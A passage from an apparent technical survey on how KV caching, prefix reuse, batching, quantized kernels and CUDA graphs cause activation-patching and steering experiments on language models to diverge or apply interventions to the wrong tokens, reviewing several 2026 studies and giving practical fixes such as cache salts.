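Patching a single layer gave a median recovery of −0.019%, which is essentially none. Patching all layers made the divergence slightly worse on average, by 5.34% in LLaMA-2, 2.56% in Mistral and 2.88% in Gemma. Chodavarapu and Xu conclude that the difference must be in the KV cache, not the residual stream.

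The uncached run keeps nothing from the patched pass. At the next step it recomputes every position from the tokens without the patch, so the patch can have a lasting effect only if it changes the token chosen in that pass. If the KL is spread evenly over the 32 steps, even a perfect repair of one step would remove only about 3% of it. The experiment would therefore have found almost no recovery, no matter where the difference was.

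In a cached run, a patch would change the keys and values of the patched position but not those of earlier positions. Suppose the cache holds 500 tokens and a hook replaces the residual stream of token 501 at every layer. Later tokens will attend to the changed keys and values of token 501. The keys and values of tokens 1 to 500 stay as they were, including any rounding differences in them.

Each layer computes a token's key and value from the residual stream at that position, so the cache and the residual stream are not separate places where a difference could be. Patching the stream at all 500 earlier positions while the model processes them would also replace their keys and values, apart from rounding in the multiplication that produces them. Recovery depends on which positions the patch covers, and Chodavarapu and Xu patched only one.

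They acknowledge that their argument works by elimination, and name direct patching of the cached keys and values as the most important next experiment.

### Exact repeats that differ from the live run

Lorup (2026) ran that kind of experiment in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, after measuring how far two cache paths diverge. Lorup compared a live cache, which the model had built while generating, with a cache built in a single prefill of the same tokens. The model was a variant of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that writes three lines of reasoning, merges them and then answers. It worked on 200 graduate-level questions from GPQA.

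For each question, the model generated its reasoning up to the marker that opens the merge. From there, Lorup continued the text in four ways:

- from the live cache
- from an exact copy of the live cache
- from a fresh prefill of the same tokens
- from a second, independent prefill

The copy and the second prefill are replicas that measure how much each path varies when nothing changes. All four continuations used the same tokens, positions, attention mask and batch size, and all used greedy decoding.

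In BF16, the replicas matched exactly on all 200 questions. The live and prefilled caches were never bit-identical, although they always gave the same most probable next token. The continuations later differed on 166 questions, the final answers on 49, and the correctness of the answer on 20. The first differing token came a median of 88 tokens after the switch and never before the fourth token, as expected if small differences matter only when the top tokens are nearly tied.

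Rerunning everything in FP32 removed the differences, but this did not isolate the effect of precision, because the FP32 model had written its own reasoning, which matched the BF16 reasoning on only one of the 200 questions. Lorup therefore froze the 200 BF16 texts, which were 1,025 to 5,080 tokens long, and built both kinds of cache for each text in both formats. Lorup imitated live generation by feeding the model the frozen text one token at a time.

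| On the same 200 texts | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Caches not bit-identical | 200 | 200 |
| Median relative difference between caches | 1.2% | 0.0004% |
| Most probable next token differs | 0 | 0 |
| Continuation differs | 166 | 0 |
| Final answer differs | 49 | 0 |
| Correctness differs | 20 | 0 |

FP32 made the difference between the two caches too small to change any token in these 200 cases, but did not eliminate it. The data are still compatible with tokens changing in up to about 1.9% of cases. The test also doesn't show which operation causes the difference, because switching to FP32 changes all the arithmetic, both in building the cache and in continuing from it.

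Reading 12 newly generated texts token by token produced caches that matched those from live generation in every bit at all 48 layers, and the continuations were identical. An experimenter who has saved only the tokens may therefore be able to recover the live cache by this slower method. Lorup showed this for one software setup, with the same batch size in both runs.

Building a cache the same way twice can give the same output both times (replica stability) without giving the output the original run would have given (fidelity to the live state). One-shot prefill had perfect replica stability, but its continuation differed from the live one on 83% of questions.

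Lorup started the audit because of an error of this kind. An earlier analysis had replayed stored reasoning and concluded that training was failing at the merge stage. The replay did not match the live cache, so this conclusion did not describe the model's actual behaviour.

Interpretability experiments can run into the same problem. An experimenter may let a model generate an answer, save the text, and later feed it back in a single pass to record activations. Patching those activations into a live run also carries over the rounding difference between prefilling and token-by-token generation. How much this matters would depend on the size of the effect under study. Lorup's comparison included no steering vector or patch of this kind.

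### Transplanting the cache

To test whether the difference came from the cache, Lorup exchanged the two runs' caches. The prefilled run received copies of the live-style keys and values at all 48 layers, and the live-style run received copies of the prefilled ones. Each run kept its own tokens, positions and already computed next-token logits. Both runs preferred the same next token, so both continuations began with that token.

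Lorup chose 24 texts on which the two paths were known to diverge and eight on which they agreed, then swapped the caches between runs. In all 24 diverging cases, and in both directions, the run that received a cache produced exactly the text of the run the cache came from. In the other eight cases, the swap did not change the text.

Choosing cases with a known difference could have favoured the result, so Lorup repeated the test on a later checkpoint of the model, using 48 texts selected only by length and identifier. The two paths diverged on 43 of them, and every recipient again followed its donor in both directions. The exchange produced no new text in the other five cases, but five controls are too few to rule out a true artifact rate as high as 43%.

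The transplants show that the stored keys and values were sufficient to determine which of the two texts the model wrote. Success in 24 out of 24 and 43 out of 43 cases is not very surprising, because after the swap the recipient has the donor's entire cache, the same tokens and the same positions, and a standard transformer uses nothing else from earlier tokens. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, treats a full transfer of this kind as a positive control, a test that should succeed by design. Lorup's result mainly rules out errors in the procedure and state hidden elsewhere in the software.

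A full swap also can't show whether the difference is in the keys or the values, in a few layers or all of them, or at particular tokens. It doesn't identify the kernel where the rounding began either. Both checkpoints came from one model family, and Lorup ran them on one type of GPU.

Transplanting only part of a cache could help show which part changes the output. *SCIT* (2026) describes a protocol that exchanges only keys, only values, or both, and treats the current hidden state as a separate intervention. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) exchanged cache entries at selected positions while a model processed a row of meaningless filler tokens. In one test with 50 dots, transplanting the entire filler region raised the donor's answer from rank 88 to rank 18 among possible outputs. Transplanting only 12 positions produced 93% of that improvement.

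*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) moved caches between fine-tuned models and their base models to trace learned behaviour. A cache from the fine-tuned model could transfer the learned behaviour to the base model, and a cache from the base model could remove it from the fine-tuned model. A few positions accounted for most of the change.

In these studies, the donor and the recipient differed in content or weights, so the size of the effects is not evidence about rounding. The studies do show that the method can find the positions that matter, but none of the studies discussed here has found those positions for the rounding differences between cache paths.

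*When Every Choice Is Correct* comes closest to a steering experiment. It changed an MLP activation at one token, then removed the hook before the model processed the next token. The change had already altered the stored keys and values at higher layers, and these affected the following digit. Inserting only the altered entries from layers 32 and 33 into an unedited run reduced the original answer's lead from 0.39 to 0.10 nats (natural-log units) but did not eliminate it. An intervention can therefore keep affecting the output through the cache after its hook is removed, in addition to any effect of rounding.

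### Resuming a run or feeding its text back

Many studies rebuild an intermediate state by putting the saved text into a new prompt. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how this affects estimates of token credit, or how much a token contributed to a right or wrong answer.

The procedure resembles patching, except that it replaces a token instead of an activation. It cuts a generated solution at a chosen token, generates *K* continuations with the original token and *K* with the next-best alternative, and grades the final answers:

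*credit = share correct with the original token − share correct with the alternative*

If three of four continuations are correct with the original token and two of four with the alternative, the credit is 0.25. If one answer changed between correct and incorrect, the estimate would become 0 or 0.5.

Matteson ran GSM8K problems in vLLM and selected tokens where the log-probabilities of the top two candidates were less than 1.0 apart. Matteson then generated each set of continuations three times with the same random seeds. The first pass resumed from the cache that the original run had left in memory, the second repeated the first as a replica, and the third started from a cleared cache with the text as a new prompt.

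The table shows how often the sign of the estimate (positive, zero or negative) differed from its sign in the first pass. It leaves out tokens whose credit was zero in every pass.

| Model and setting | Estimates | Replica differed | Re-fed text differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *K* = 4 | 636 | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *K* = 8 | 490 | 10.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *K* = 16 | 239 | 23.0% | 36.8% |
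| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, greedy, *K* = 1 | 189 | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B, *K* = 4 | 373 | 9.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, *K* = 4 | 370 | 20.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, batch-invariant kernels, *K* = 4 | 106 | 0% | 0% |

With the standard kernels, re-feeding the text added 14 to 28 percentage points to the disagreement between replicas. Part of that increase comes from Matteson's counting method, which included estimates that were nonzero only after re-feeding. Counting only estimates that were nonzero in the first pass reduces the increase to 7 to 21 points. Most changes were to or from zero. In the main setting, credit switched between positive and negative in 3.9% of cases after re-feeding and 1.1% in the replica.

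Matteson's replicas disagreed with each other, but Lorup's never did. Lorup kept the batch fixed at two copies of one problem, while Matteson's engine handled many requests together. Matteson's first pass also left extra entries in the cache, so the second pass could reuse more of the cache and form different batches. Comparing replicas that vary in this way measures the stability of the whole serving process, not only of the cache path.

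Matteson's comparison does not isolate the effect of rebuilding the cache, because clearing it forced the engine to prefill long texts again, which also changed the batches. Matteson did not separate the two effects by running requests one at a time, and did not repeat the re-feeding pass to see how much its results varied between runs.

The run with batch-invariant kernels showed neither effect. All three passes agreed at all 395 tokens tested, including on the log-probabilities. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused the disagreement, and it shows that one set of kernels can make prefill and decode agree. However, the test covered ten problems with one model, and Lorup found that the same batch-invariant mode in a later version of vLLM did not remove every effect of batch size.

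Prefix caching can also hide the problem. If a program feeds a text back to the same running engine, the engine may reuse the original keys and values from memory. The program then resumes the live run, at least up to the last complete cache block, although the experimenter believes it is starting from scratch. A colleague who runs the same script on a newly started server gets keys and values recomputed from the text. Matteson checked the engine's count of cached tokens in the later runs to confirm that the resumed passes used the cache.

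Noise that averages out can still affect which tokens a study selects. Across the main set of 636 estimates, re-feeding changed the average credit by −0.011, which is compatible with no bias. But when Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, only 68% of the tokens selected in either the resumed or the re-fed pass were selected in both. The overlap between the two resumed passes was 84%. For Phi-4-mini, the overlaps were 34% and 63%, respectively.

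Patching studies that keep only the attention heads or layers scoring above a threshold make a similar selection. Serving differences could likewise change which ones are kept when scores are close to the threshold. Matteson did not test patching scores, which usually come from logits and so do not change in steps of 1/*K*.

### Reused prefixes and quantized weights

In *Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026), the server handled one request at a time, so batching did not affect the results. The main workload was 80 tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns. Each task took about ten requests, and each request contained the whole conversation so far, which is the situation prefix caching is designed for. Patodiya ran the tasks using greedy decoding, with prefix reuse on and off, in vLLM and in llama.cpp, an engine people often use to run compressed models on their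 own hardware.

Without prefix reuse, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten combinations of engine, model and weight format, including the log-probability of each of 277,280 tokens. With reuse, the model followed a different trajectory on 36% to 91% of the tasks. Random variation in the engine can't explain this difference, because it would also have appeared in the runs without reuse.

Quantization made the effect larger. Patodiya repeated the comparison for Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp, using four weight formats and ten random task orders. The table also shows the result for 200 single questions from GSM8K.

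| Weights | Tasks that differed, mean | Range over ten orders | Single answers that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (F16) | 37.4% | 35.0–40.0% | 3.5% |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 59.5% | 57.5–61.3% | 44.5% |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 82.5% | 80.0–85.0% | 41.5% |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_M) | 77.1% | 72.5–81.2% | 48.0% |

At 16 bits, single answers rarely changed, but 37.4% of the multi-turn tasks did. If each of ten requests had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, 30% of tasks would change, which is not far below the observed rate. This calculation is only a rough guide, because for 4-bit weights it gives more than 99%, well above the measured 82.5%, and because the tool-use requests differ from GSM8K questions in length and content.

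The 3.5% is also far below the 100% that Chodavarapu and Xu report for FP16 on the same benchmark. The two comparisons differ, because Patodiya's server used a cache during generation in both cases and varied only whether it reused the prompt. Even so, the gap is another reason to doubt that rounding alone changed every one of Chodavarapu and Xu's texts.

Quantization could increase divergence by creating more near-ties or by widening the numerical difference between cache paths. Patodiya measured both for Qwen2.5-7B. From 16-bit to 3-bit weights, the share of near-ties rose only about 1.2-fold, while the cache path's effect on the gap between the top two logits grew 4.9-fold. The median change in that gap was 0.028 at 16 bits and 0.16 at 4 bits.

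To separate the effect of rounding the weights from that of the arithmetic, Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which kept the rounded values but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. Over four task orders, the share of tasks that differed fell from 81.9% to 33.4%, close to the original 16-bit model's 37.5%. So most of the increase comes from the kernels for quantized weights.

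On the GPU in these tests, llama.cpp uses one kernel for quantized weights when it processes up to eight tokens and another for longer inputs. Decode therefore computes keys and values with the first kernel, while a long prefill computes them with the second. Both kernels round activations to 8 bits, so a tiny difference in an activation can change the value it rounds to. Patodiya did not determine whether the change of kernel or the 8-bit rounding contributes more to the difference in keys and values.

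The amplification may be specific to llama.cpp, because Patodiya ran vLLM only with 16-bit weights. The basic effect appeared in both engines. In vLLM, prefix reuse changed the output on 62.5% of tasks for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### When earlier requests affect the result

Prefix reuse makes a result depend on what the server did before. By default, llama.cpp also keeps a separate store of whole conversations, which it searches for text similar to a new request. Running the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B tasks twice gave different results on 1 of 80 tasks with this store off and on 31 with it on. When, between the two cached runs, Patodiya ran all the tasks with prefix reuse turned off, the number rose to 62.

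This variation is also repeatable. In another test, Patodiya put the cache into a known state before each of 100 GSM8K questions, running three sessions for each of four weight formats. Both the cached and the recomputed answers repeated on every question in all 12 sessions. But the cached answers still differed from the recomputed ones on 2 questions at 16 bits, 43 at 8 bits, 43 at 4 bits, and 60 at 3 bits.

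If an experiment runs an unsteered baseline and then the steered arm on the same server, the steered arm starts with whatever the baseline left in the cache, which can affect its output. Restarting the server before each arm removes that difference. In one of Patodiya's vLLM configurations, two cached runs, each on a fresh server, agreed on all 80 tasks, while two runs on a shared server disagreed on 7 tasks in one session and 22 in another.

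### Individual answers change while average accuracy barely moves

Lorup and Patodiya both counted how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong when only the cache path changed. Patodiya's figures combine five GSM8K configurations.

| Change of cache path | Answers compared | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorup: live cache to prefilled cache, BF16 | 200 | 11 | 9 | +2 |
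| Patodiya: recomputed prefix to reused prefix | 1,300 | 13 | 7 | +6 |

Changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. If each of 20 changes is equally likely to help or hurt, the net change will typically be about four or five answers either way, so neither result is evidence that one path is better. The results also don't prove that accuracy stays the same. Lorup's 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to +5.5 percentage points, which includes the gains that many steering papers report. Patodiya's is narrower, from −0.15 to +1.15 points.

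The changes matter most for claims about individual questions. Suppose a team compares an unsteered live run with a steered run that starts from a prefilled transcript, and studies the questions that the steering vector "fixed". In Lorup's data, the change of cache path alone would have fixed 11 questions and broken nine. The average would barely change, but the team could attribute rounding differences to the steering vector and look for a mechanism to explain them.

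Faulty scoring can make the changes look more common than they are. Patodiya's first scoring program accepted only the answer format the prompt asked for, so it marked 13% to 37% of responses wrong for their format alone. This inflated the number of changes in correctness about fourfold. Fixing the error required only rescoring the saved texts.

Chodavarapu and Xu's results are the exception, with cached runs more accurate in 8 of 9 conditions. But their models solved only 1.1% to 6.6% of the problems, while Patodiya's solved about 90% on the same benchmark. Their significance tests count 3,500 pairs per condition, from 700 problems with five seeds each. The seed should have no effect under greedy decoding, so the pairs in those conditions probably repeat the same 700 results five times. If so, the gap between LLaMA-2's greedy accuracy with the cache (3.3%) and without it (2.0%) is about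 nine problems.

Patodiya does not rule out a real bias in Chodavarapu and Xu's setup, but notes that they had no control showing that each path gave the same output when repeated. If something other than rounding made their texts differ at the start, it could also have caused the difference in accuracy.

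## How caching and batching change which tokens an intervention reaches

Apart from rounding, a hook that adds *αv* at every position, or only at token 6, carries out the same intervention with or without a KV cache. A hook that adds *αv* at the last position of each pass does not, because token 6 is no longer last once the model generates token 7. Without a cache, the next pass then recomputes token 6 without *αv*.

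### Steering the last position

Suppose a hook steers the last position after layer 10. With a cache, the tokens steered in earlier passes stay steered, but without one, only the newest token is steered.

A simplified calculation shows how much the two runs can differ. Suppose one attention head in layer 11 attends equally to all positions and copies the *v* present at each. With *α* = 1, the hook directly adds one unit of *v* to the newest token in every pass. The table shows how much more the head adds.

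| Pass | Positions so far | Last-position hook, cache | Last-position hook, no cache | Hook at every position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 100 | 105 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1 |

By the hundredth pass, the cached run is close to steering every position, while the uncached run adds almost nothing beyond the direct effect. The amounts would differ in real heads, which attend unevenly, but the cached run would still have 100 steered positions and the uncached run 1.

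An experimenter can reproduce the cached intervention without a cache by steering every position from the last prompt token onward. Reproducing the uncached intervention with a cache takes more computation, because the engine has to process each token again without steering before storing its keys and values.

The first row of the table is the same for both runs, so a patching experiment that measures only the first predicted token avoids this problem if the cache starts empty. The problem also disappears if the hook acts after the last layer, because no later attention layer uses the changed activations.

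Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that activation steering can build up across layers and over time, which makes it sensitive to the coefficient. They offer this as intuition, but it fits a last-position hook used with a cache, because each pass leaves one more steered token for later tokens to attend to.

Two studies of steered models suggest that the choice of positions matters. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) applied one vector, meant to make a model more autonomous, to different parts of the computation. The table shows the effect on how much the model asked instead of acting, as Cohen's *d* (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation).

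| Where the vector acted | *α* | Effect on asking | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens only | 1 | −0.16 | 0.674 |
| Generated tokens only | 2 | −0.20 | 0.359 |
| Prompt tokens only | 2 | −0.64 | 0.0007 |
| All tokens | 2 | −0.76 | <0.0001 |

Steering the prompt alone produced most of the effect, and steering only the generated tokens produced no detectable effect. For another trait, deference, steering the prompt alone worked better than steering everything. These results come from one model that carries part of its context in a recurrent state instead of a KV cache, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary transformers.

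*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trained vectors for use on a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. These vectors work mainly by changing the KV cache that the generated tokens later read. The paper reports that vectors made for steering the whole sequence can't be reused on the prompt unchanged, because the best direction is different and the coefficient has to be chosen again. If a change in engine settings turns one kind of steering into the other, the experimenter may be testing a vector on a different set of tokens from the one it was made for.

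### Patching one token of the prompt

Even a patch at a fixed prompt token can reach the wrong token, because the token's row in the tensor that the hook receives changes while its number in the prompt stays the same. Suppose an experimenter wants to patch token 10 of a 40-token prompt, counting from 1.

| How the engine runs the request | Tokens in the pass | What the hook has to do |
|---|---|---|
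| One prefill pass | 1–40 | Change row 10 |
| Decode with a cache | The newest token | Nothing, because the cache already holds the patched keys and values |
| Every pass without a cache | All tokens so far | Change row 10 every time |
| Prefill in chunks of 16 | 1–16, then 17–32, then 33–40 | Change row 10 of the first chunk only |
| Prefill after reusing 32 cached tokens | 33–40 | It can't apply the patch, because the model never processes token 10 |

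Removing a hook after the first pass is correct with a cache, but without one the patch is missing from the second generated token onward.

A hook that always changes row 10 works in a single prefill pass, but with chunks of 16 tokens it changes tokens 10 and 26. Patching the first prompt token is riskier because a single request has only one row during decode, so a hook that changes row 1 also replaces the activation of every generated token. If the target row is missing, the hook may raise an error or apply no patch, depending on how the experimenter wrote it.

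Chunking affects last-position steering too. In the example, the hook would steer tokens 16, 32 and 40 instead of only token 40. If the engine sizes the chunks to fit around other requests, the set of steered tokens depends on those requests.

Evicting a request can change the intervention partway through an answer. Suppose an engine evicts a request with a 40-token prompt after generating 25 tokens, then later rebuilds its cache by prefilling all 65. A hook that acts only during decode steered the 25 generated tokens the first time, but may skip them during the rebuild because they are now processed as prefill. A last-position hook would steer only token 65 during the rebuild. Copying the cache to other memory and loading it back would have preserved the steered states.

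Speculative decoding, which saves time by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one pass, also changes which token is last in a pass. In one of Verma's speed tests, which did not involve steering, vLLM guessed up to four tokens by copying from earlier text. Such a pass can contain the newest token and four guesses, so a last-position hook would steer only the fourth guess, which the engine might then reject.

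Saved activations can have missing rows for similar reasons. vLLM-Omni is a vLLM project for models that handle several kinds of input. Its developers' proposal, *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O* (2026), describes a prompt whose hidden states had 57 rows without prefix caching and 25 with it, because the engine reused the first 32 tokens from the cache and returned no hidden states for them. An experimenter who took row 10 as token 10 would have the activation for token 42 and would patch it into the wrong position in the next run.

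### When steered and unsteered requests share a cache

Prefix caching can also mix the two arms of an experiment. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page of the engine's documentation, explains how it decides that two requests can share stored states. vLLM divides the tokens into blocks and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each full block from three ingredients:

- the hash of the block before it
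- the tokens in the block
- extra values, such as the ID of a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights), hashes of images, and an optional cache salt

A LoRA adapter changes the keys and values a model computes for a text, so requests with different adapters should not share them. A steering vector also changes them, but the page does not list steering settings among the extra values included in the hash. Unless a steering tool adds those settings, steered and unsteered requests with the same tokens get the same hashes.

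Suppose each block holds 16 tokens, and a hook steers every token of a 40-token prompt. The prompt fills two blocks and leaves eight tokens over. If the steered request runs first, it fills both blocks with steered keys and values. The baseline's block hashes then match, so it reuses the steered keys and values for the first 32 tokens and computes only the last eight. If the baseline runs first, the steered request reuses unsteered keys and values for those 32 tokens, and the hook steers only the last eight.

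| Order | Steered prompt tokens in the steered arm | Steered prompt tokens in the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Steered arm first | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Baseline first | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Either order removes four fifths of the intended difference between the prompts, so the vector will probably look weaker than it is. If the hook also steers generated tokens, that steering remains. But if it steers only the prompt, and the prompt ends exactly at a block boundary, almost none of the intervention may remain. The engine still has to process at least one prompt token to predict the next token, because the cache stores keys and values but no logits.

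Repeating the experiment in the same order on a fresh server can give the same wrong answer every time. Sending both arms at once does not help, because according to vLLM, the engine registers full cache blocks as soon as it allocates them so that other requests in the same batch can reuse them.

A sweep over coefficients has the same problem. If the runs use *α* = 0, 2, 4 and 8 in that order, the run at 0 fills the cache with unsteered blocks and the other three reuse them. The resulting curve may be nearly flat, as if the model barely responded to the vector.

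In activation patching, the corrupted run and the patched run always have the same tokens, since only an activation differs. Suppose an experimenter patches token 10 of the 40-token prompt at each of 32 layers. If the unpatched corrupted run goes first, all the patched runs reuse its first block, the hook never runs on token 10, and every layer scores 0 apart from rounding. If the run patched at layer 5 goes first, the later runs reuse that patch and every layer scores roughly the same as layer 5. With 16-token blocks, a prompt as short as "The Colosseum is in" is safe because it does not fill a block, but adding a chat template or a few worked examples could easily make it long enough to fill one.

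Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations inserted into their prompt, are especially vulnerable to prefix caching errors. An experimenter may ask the same question about many activations, so the prompt text is the same in every call. If prefix caching covers the position of the inserted activation, the oracle could answer about the activation from an earlier call. The oracle's LoRA ID would not prevent this, because it doesn't change between calls either.

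### Steered states that outlast the steering

vLLM also caches blocks that fill up during generation. Its documentation gives an example with four-token blocks, in which the prompt is ABCDEF and the model generates G, H and I. The second block starts with E and F from the prompt and fills up with G and H, and from then on other requests can reuse it.

Prefix caching can carry steering into later turns of a conversation, because each new request usually contains all the earlier messages. Suppose a team steers the first answer, then turns steering off and asks a second question to see whether the model returns to normal. If the first prompt and answer contain 70 tokens, the engine can reuse the steered keys and values for the first 64, which fill four 16-token blocks. It computes the last six tokens and the new question with no hook active, but the model still attends mostly to steered keys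 and values.

If the server evicts those blocks before the second question arrives, the engine recomputes all 70 tokens without steering. The text of the first, steered answer can still influence the second, but the steered states are gone. Whether the behaviour appears to persist could therefore depend on how busy the server was. A team studying persistence has to decide whether stored states are part of the intervention, and then consistently keep or remove them in every run.

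### Keeping the arms apart

Giving a baseline and a steered request different cache salts prevents them from sharing any cached blocks. vLLM provides these salts to keep users' cached data apart. A salt is a string that the client sends with the request and the engine includes in the hash of the first block. Each block's hash depends on the previous block's hash, so a different salt changes the hash of every block.

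Two salts, one for each arm, are enough only if the intervention's settings stay fixed. Otherwise, each combination of settings that changes the stored states needs its own salt, including changes to the vector, coefficient, layers or positions. A sweep over four coefficients needs four salts, and a patching sweep over 32 layers needs 32, plus one for the unpatched run.

A cache salt shared by requests with the same vector, coefficient and layer still fails if the hook steers only the last prompt position. Suppose one steered request has a 32-token prompt and the next has a 50-token prompt that begins with the same 32 tokens. In the first request, the hook steers token 32, the last in the prompt, and the engine caches it in a full block. The second request reuses this block, so its token 32 is also steered, even though it is not the last. With such a hook, each request needs its own salt.

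Turning off prefix caching with the option `--no-enable-prefix-caching` is simpler. AWS's *How to use vLLM Neuron features in your deployment* notes that prefix caching is on by default in vLLM for Amazon's AI chips, as it is in standard vLLM. With caching off, the engine processes every prompt token, which also solves the problem of missing activations, but it runs more slowly when many prompts begin with the same long text.

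Large installations may have a second cache outside the engine. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes systems in which a connector saves keys and values to external storage so that other servers can load them. The connector makes its own lookup key from the prefix and whatever other information it has, and it treats requests with the same lookup key as equivalent. A salt that separates two arms inside vLLM might therefore not separate them in the external store. Restarting the server would clear the engine's own cache but not the external one.

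When a program deletes or moves parts of the cache, the tokens alone no longer determine the stored state, so matching on tokens can retrieve the wrong one. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by extending the index used to find reusable states, aiming to reuse a state only when it is equivalent to the one the request needs. Steering would need a similar index that includes the intervention.

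### Padding and joined requests

Batching can misplace an intervention even when every request has its own cache. Research libraries usually store activations in a tensor with one row per prompt and one column per position. When prompts differ in length, the library fills out the shorter rows with padding tokens, which the attention mask hides from the real tokens. For generation, the library usually pads on the left so that all the prompts end in the same column.

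Suppose a six-token prompt shares a batch with a nine-token prompt. With left padding, the shorter prompt occupies columns 4 to 9 of the batch. A hook that steers column 2 reaches token 2 of the longer prompt, but in the shorter one it changes only padding, which no real token attends to. If the experimenter runs the shorter prompt alone, the same hook steers its token 2. Many experimenters develop hooks on a single prompt, where this error can't occur.

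With right padding, column 2 is always token 2, but the last column is padding for every prompt except the longest. A hook written for one layout can therefore edit the wrong position in the other without raising an error. Padding can also distort the steering vector if the experimenter computes it by averaging activations over all columns, including the padding.

Left padding may also change the position numbers that the model receives. If the program numbers positions by column, the six-token prompt starts at position 4. Models that learn a separate vector for each position number, such as GPT-2, then compute different activations. Rotary position encoding depends only on the distances between tokens, so shifting every token equally has no effect in exact arithmetic.

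Inference engines avoid most padding by joining requests. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that engines such as vLLM flatten prefill and decode tokens from different requests into a single tensor with one row per token. The tensor has no request dimension, so a hook needs each request's start and end positions.

Suppose request A is prefilling six tokens while B and C each decode one. The tensor has eight rows: 1 to 6 belong to A, 7 to B and 8 to C. A hook that adds *αv* to the last row steers only C. A hook that adds *αv* to every row steers all three requests, even if one of them is meant to be the unsteered baseline. A hook on row 2 reaches A's second token in this pass, but in the next pass, when all three requests are decoding, row 2 belongs to B.

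Alan Cooney's plug-in *vLLM-Lens* solves this by reading the request boundaries and request IDs that vLLM keeps for each pass. In the example, the boundaries are 0, 6, 7 and 8. The plug-in then applies the hook only to the slice of tokens belonging to the request that specified it. A slice still contains only the tokens in the current pass, so patching token 10 also requires knowing how many of the request's tokens came before the slice.

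### Recorded GPU operations and several GPUs

A fast engine replays a recorded sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph. The replay does not rerun Python code, including PyTorch hooks, so a hook attached after the recording has no effect on the replayed pass. If the hook was attached before the recording, the graph may include its GPU operations, but any position or coefficient stored as an ordinary Python number would stay fixed at its recorded value.

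Graphs also reintroduce a little padding. Blum and colleagues note that engines record graphs for a fixed set of batch sizes. If three decoding requests run in a graph recorded for four, the fourth row is padding, so a hook that edits only the last row affects none of the requests.

Splitting a model across GPUs can change the strength of the intervention. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes some of the attention heads but keeps a copy of the whole residual stream. *vLLM-Lens* therefore steers on every GPU. If the heads were split evenly across four GPUs and a hook ran on only one, only a quarter of the heads in the next layer would read the steered stream.

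The opposite mistake can happen when the steering vector is added before the GPUs sum their partial results. If each of four GPUs adds *αv* to its own part of the attention output, the sum contains 4*αv*. Moving the experiment to two GPUs would then halve the effective coefficient. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, steered attention outputs on four GPUs with the cache on and reported that the outputs shifted steadily as *α* changed. Anyone who repeats such a run on a different number of GPUs should check whether the code adds the vector before or after the sum.

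### How the steering tools differ

Tools built on vLLM take care of some of these details. The table compares four of them.

| Tool | How it finds the right tokens | How it works with CUDA graphs |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Hook, version 1 | Reads settings attached to each request | Builds steering into the graph by default |
| vLLM-Lens | Reads request boundaries and IDs, and accepts a list of positions | Uses PyTorch hooks |
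| EasySteer | Adds the stage and token information to vLLM's record of the pass | Has an optimised mode that covers some kinds of steering |
| OrigaMI | Marks which interventions are active for each request | Compiles interventions into the graph |

vLLM-Lens probably needs eager mode, as PyTorch hooks do in the plug-in by Ko and colleagues. If so, comparing a run in vLLM-Lens with an ordinary vLLM baseline also compares two modes of execution.

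Xu and colleagues describe how EasySteer finds the right tokens. Blum and colleagues, who built a competing system, say that EasySteer falls back to much slower execution for kinds of steering that its optimised mode doesn't cover, though this may have changed since.

NNsight, a library in which researchers write interventions as a graph of operations, also has a version for vLLM. The main comparison comes from a post by the developers of *vLLM-Lens*, a competing tool. When they wrote it, NNsight's vLLM version had recently gained tensor parallelism but could not yet place different layers on different GPUs. They found NNsight's graphs hard to debug.

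How these tools handle prefix caching is much less clear. Ko and colleagues and the vLLM-Lens documentation explain how to separate the requests within a pass, but not what happens when a cache hit removes tokens from the pass. *EasySteer by ZJU-REAL*, an entry in the SourcePulse software directory, lists missing support for prefix caching and chunked prefill as a limitation. This source is second-hand and concerns reading hidden states, not steering. Without a clear statement from the developers, the safest choice is to turn prefix caching off.

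Prefix caching is less of a problem when reading only the last token. The older version 0 of IBM's *vLLM Hook* can save activations for either the last token or all tokens. A prefix-cache hit should not affect the last token's activations, since the engine always has to process the last prompt token, but it could leave gaps when saving activations for all tokens.

In conditional steering, a cache hit can skip the condition check as well as the intervention. Blum and colleagues implement a method that compares each token's activation in layer 12 with a reference vector and, if the two are similar enough, adds a refusal vector in layers 15 to 23. If the token that would trigger the refusal is in a reused block, the engine neither tests nor steers it.

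### Editing the cache on purpose

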